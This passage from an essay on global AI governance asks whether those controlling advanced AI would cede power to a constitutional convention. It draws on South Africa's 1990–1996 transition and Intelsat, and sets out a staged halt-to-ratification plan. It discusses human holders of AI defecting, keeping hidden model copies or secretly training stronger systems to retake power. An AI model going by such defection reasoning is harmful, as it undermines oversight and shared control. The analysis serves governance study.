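A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports part of this. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if they had to redistribute political power to use them. However, the players could rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules, and the partners of whoever controls AI would have no such enforcer.

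MacAskill's favourite precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the interim agreements favoured the United States, giving it about 60 per cent of the votes, and in return it promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Those talks began in 1969 and produced agreements that took effect in 1973, so the dominant founder kept its promise. But a satellite telephone network is worth little if other countries do not connect to it, and nobody could use satellites to rule those countries.

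MacAskill's draft treaty would similarly require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The delay would give the negotiators better advice, some of it from AI. It would also mean renegotiating when the leading member might need the others least.

### South Africa, 1990–1996

South Africa's white minority government gave up power to an elected majority even though it had a strong army and police force. In February 1990 it offered to negotiate with the liberation movements, of which the African National Congress (ANC) was the largest. The parties nearly failed to agree on who would write the new constitution. The ANC and its allies insisted on an elected assembly, since none of the negotiators had won a free election. The government feared that an assembly with a black majority would ignore the minority's interests.

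The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes how South Africa's negotiators agreed on an interim constitution and 34 principles for the final one, including universal suffrage, protected rights, independent courts and real powers for the provinces. An elected parliament would also serve as the constitutional assembly and would have two years to adopt a text by a two-thirds majority. The text would have no force until a new Constitutional Court certified that all of it complied with the principles.

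The negotiating parties approved the interim constitution in November 1993. In December the white-dominated parliament also approved it, voting to end its own rule. The vote was 247 to 45, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform*, part of a database on peace agreements.

South African History Online reports that the election of April 1994 gave the ANC 312 of the assembly's 490 members (63.7 per cent). This was 15 short of the two thirds it needed, so the ANC had to bargain with at least one other party. On 8 May 1996, about 86 per cent of the members voted for the final text.

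In September the court refused to certify the text. The judges found, among other things, that it made the constitution too easy to amend, failed to entrench the bill of rights and left the provinces with substantially less power than before. They stressed that they had no say over the assembly's political choices, and that the faults should be easy to correct. The assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, and the court certified it on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996).

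This is an exception to Elster's rule, because the assembly obeyed limits that unelected negotiators had placed on it. One reason is that the ANC had itself agreed to those limits. By September 1996 it also led the government, so it could obey the court by accepting some corrections, without losing power. Defying the court would have risked a settlement that had given the ANC almost everything it wanted.

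### Why the old government and the army complied

The settlement made compliance valuable to the people who were losing power, which means a higher C in the model. Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, had proposed a "sunset clause", under which the parties would share power for a limited time. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* describes the resulting package. Every party with more than 5 per cent of the vote would have seats in the cabinet for up to five years, the old civil servants would keep their jobs for at least as long, and the ANC would consider a general amnesty. Slovo's reasons were that the ANC had no civil service of its own and that he would rather have officials work for the new government than sabotage it.

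Amnesty was the most painful concession. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty*, the government pushed through a law in 1992 that critics called a blanket pardon for security force members who had tortured and killed. The later settlement required amnesty applicants to disclose what they had done, but many victims still saw killers go free in return for meagre confessions.

The army was the greatest danger. In 1992 military analysts told The Christian Science Monitor that the army was reluctant to accept multiparty control (*South African Military Is Seen As Potential Threat to Negotiations*). The clearest threat came from Constand Viljoen, a retired chief of the armed forces who wanted a separate Afrikaner state. In a 2001 interview on the news site IOL, he said he had mobilised between 50,000 and 60,000 armed men in 1993.

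Viljoen had concluded that a war would be a bloodbath, ruin the economy and probably bring in other countries. In March 1994 he sent men to support the ruler of Bophuthatswana, one of the nominally independent black "homelands". A white extremist militia ignored his orders to leave, local troops mutinied, and the weapons meant for his men went to the public. He decided he could not control such an operation, and that day he registered his party for the election.

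Historians have to allow for Viljoen's interest in telling the story this way. The Sunday Times' obituary *Constand Viljoen* (2020) accepts that he came close to a coup. The Citizen's *How Constand Viljoen conned Madiba into believing in his SADF coup threat* argues that he was bluffing to win guarantees for white wealth and land, and that serving generals were much less keen than he claimed. On this account, when Viljoen told Georg Meiring, the head of the army, that they could take the country "in an afternoon", Meiring replied, "Yes, but what do we do the morning after?"

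Meiring's question suggests that p in the model should be the chance of keeping power, not just of seizing it. The army could probably have occupied the government buildings, but it could not have run a country in which whites were about an eighth of the population, black workers staffed the mines and factories, and the ANC's armed wing had hidden weapons.

The new order also included its former enemies. In April 1994 it combined seven forces into a single army, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*. By June 1995 the army had taken in about 10,500 former guerrillas, Peace Accords Matrix also reports, and eleven of them had become generals. Viljoen's party won 14 seats in the assembly.

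In *Aprendizaje constitucional*, the political theorist Andrew Arato treats South Africa as a model of legitimate constitution-making. Its sequence of agreed principles, free election and independent court deserves the praise, but it worked among parties that had already concluded they could not win by force.

### What an AI holder would lack

A holder with superintelligence would lack several of the conditions that made the old South African government comply.

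South Africa's rulers depended on workers who could strike and soldiers who could mutiny. Those who control AI might be able to automate their factories, police and army. They would then depend on far fewer people, and Meiring's question would be easier to answer.

A leading AI project might also expect to grow stronger, and so have reason to wait. South Africa's government, by contrast, faced sanctions, a weak economy and a growing black majority by 1990, so it had reason to settle before its position got worse.

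Countries without advanced AI would also be a weaker opposition than the ANC, which had millions of supporters, an armed wing and allies abroad. They would have votes in a convention but perhaps no way to punish a holder of advanced AI that ignored them. South Africa already had a single state, with courts and officials whose authority both sides recognised, whereas a global convention would have to create a judge with no guarantee that the holder would obey it.

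A holder that only enforced a halt would be much more like the South African government. It would have no superintelligence to replace its soldiers, and it would need other countries to watch chip factories, share intelligence and accept the losses a halt would bring. Its position might also weaken as chips spread and cheaper ways of training AI became known. A halt is therefore probably the best time to hand authority to a convention.

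### Speed and the division of tasks

Even if those who control AI were willing to be bound, a convention might be too slow. South Africa's transition took nearly seven years from the first offer of talks to the final certification of its constitution, and AI could change radically in far less time. The chatbot consultations that Landemore proposes could collect opinions within a week, but delegates would still have to bargain and legislatures to ratify the result.

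A better reply is to keep urgent decisions away from the assembly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that members set values and review conduct while officials handle emergencies. This division of labour would also suit a founding convention and any later assembly it provided for. The French climate convention set values when it turned an emissions target into policies and debated who should bear the cost. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis must be quick and sharing the details widely could be dangerous.

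The weak point is deciding what counts as an emergency. Under the Chicago draft, only the Chamber of Guardians could propose a state of emergency. If those who control AI had the same privilege, they could use it to postpone a handover indefinitely. A convention could guard against this by making emergency powers expire automatically and by requiring officials to keep records they cannot alter. Reviewing those records would come too late to undo some mistakes, such as wrongly restarting a dangerous training run, though an assembly could still punish the official responsible.

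### Secrecy, competence and undemocratic delegates

Much of the important information about advanced AI is secret, for good reasons. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and a full account of a system's dangerous abilities might help someone use them. But delegates can decide who may approve a training run without knowing how to carry one out. The public was able to debate the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's plan for atomic energy even though the report did not explain how to build a bomb.

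Secrecy is a harder problem because it lets the holder decide what the delegates believe. South Africa's government secretly built six atomic bombs and dismantled them before admitting in March 1993 that they had existed. Dismantling the bombs spared the negotiators an argument about who would inherit them, and international inspectors could check the records and account for the uranium. A holder could promise to delete a dangerous model, but inspectors would find it much harder to prove that no copy remained.

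Critics also doubt that ordinary delegates could understand the subject. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes a public assembly on AI in which expert witnesses write short memos, give presentations and answer questions. Her team surveys participants before and afterwards to see how much they have learned, but does not make them pass a test before voting. Parliaments legislate on medicine and nuclear power with similar help. It matters more who picks the experts, because experts who all work for the holder may teach delegates only the holder's point of view.

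Another difficulty is that delegates from undemocratic states would speak for rulers whom their people cannot remove. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that a global democracy might even favour authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people said that rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

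However, the survey asked people about governing their own country, and someone who admires a strong leader at home may still fear a foreign one. MacAskill argues for a coalition on the grounds that each member will want checks because it fears domination by the others. That argument applies equally to China's government, which has the same fear. If China were left out, it would also be free to ignore a halt. A compromise based on South Africa's example would have those who hold power negotiate the first stage, however they were chosen, and elected delegates write the final text wherever elections are possible.

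### If ratification fails

A draft may also fail, as it did in Iceland and Chile, leaving the old arrangements in place. If an AI convention's draft failed, whoever controls the AI would stay in charge, and would therefore have a reason to want it to fail.

South Africa's negotiators had planned for deadlock. If the assembly could not reach a two-thirds majority, a panel of experts would suggest amendments, and the text could then go to a referendum, where it needed 60 per cent. If that failed, the president had to dissolve parliament, and the next elected assembly could adopt a constitution with 60 per cent of its members. The ANC already had 63.7 per cent, so its opponents could expect that stalling would eventually let it write the constitution alone, subject to the court and the principles. In March 1996 the assembly passed the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment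 Act*, which added a procedure to follow if the court refused the text. The assembly needed that procedure six months later.

An AI convention could copy this by choosing a default the holder would dislike. If a draft failed, the halt would continue, no single country could resume development, and a second convention would meet under an easier voting rule. This works only if other countries can enforce the default, so the safeguards that lower p have to be in place before the vote.

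### From halt to ratification

Suppose that a serious accident persuades the United States, China and a dozen other countries to enforce a halt. The United States has the most capable models. A handover to a founding convention might then take about two and a half years:

1. **Halt (month 0).** The coalition stops large training runs, counts advanced chips and lets members inspect one another's data centres. *It fails if* one member continues in secret or outsiders can carry on training.
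2. **Principles (months 1–3).** Governments agree on a short list of principles, a date for the convention, a panel of judges and a default if ratification fails. *It fails if* the United States delays because it expects to be stronger later.
3. **Shared control (months 3–6).** Members divide the keys to the most capable models and install shared kill switches. The staged transfer in the Baruch Plan left most of the risk with the Soviet Union, so here each American step coincides with a Chinese one. *It fails if* either side keeps a hidden copy, or if inspections reveal so much about its defences that it pulls out.
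4. **Delegates (months 6–9).** Countries elect their delegates where they can and appoint them elsewhere. *It fails if* governments send only loyal officials, or if so many countries stay away that the convention cannot claim to speak for the world.
5. **Drafting (months 9–18).** Delegates decide who may license, inspect, halt and resume, while officials deal with emergencies under limits set in step 2. *It fails if* the holder controls the evidence, or declares an emergency and suspends the talks.
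6. **Review (months 18–20).** The judges compare the draft with the principles and may send it back. *It fails if* the judges give in to pressure, or if the convention or the holder ignores them.
7. **Ratification (months 20–30).** The text needs approval from two thirds of the world's countries, containing two thirds of its people. *It fails if* India and China both refuse, since they have about 35 per cent of the world's population. It also fails in practice if the United States refuses, whatever the rule says.

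If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, that rises to about 70 per cent. The third step is probably the hardest, because the holder must give up effective control before it has seen the constitution. But if the holder keeps control until ratification, the delegates will spend nine months writing a text that the holder can reject without penalty.

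After ratification, the United States would hand over its remaining keys. If shared control had reduced its chance of retaking power to 0.4, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 to it, while complying would be worth 40. If it had secretly trained a much stronger system during the talks and its chance of retaking power were 0.9, breaking the agreement would be worth 85.
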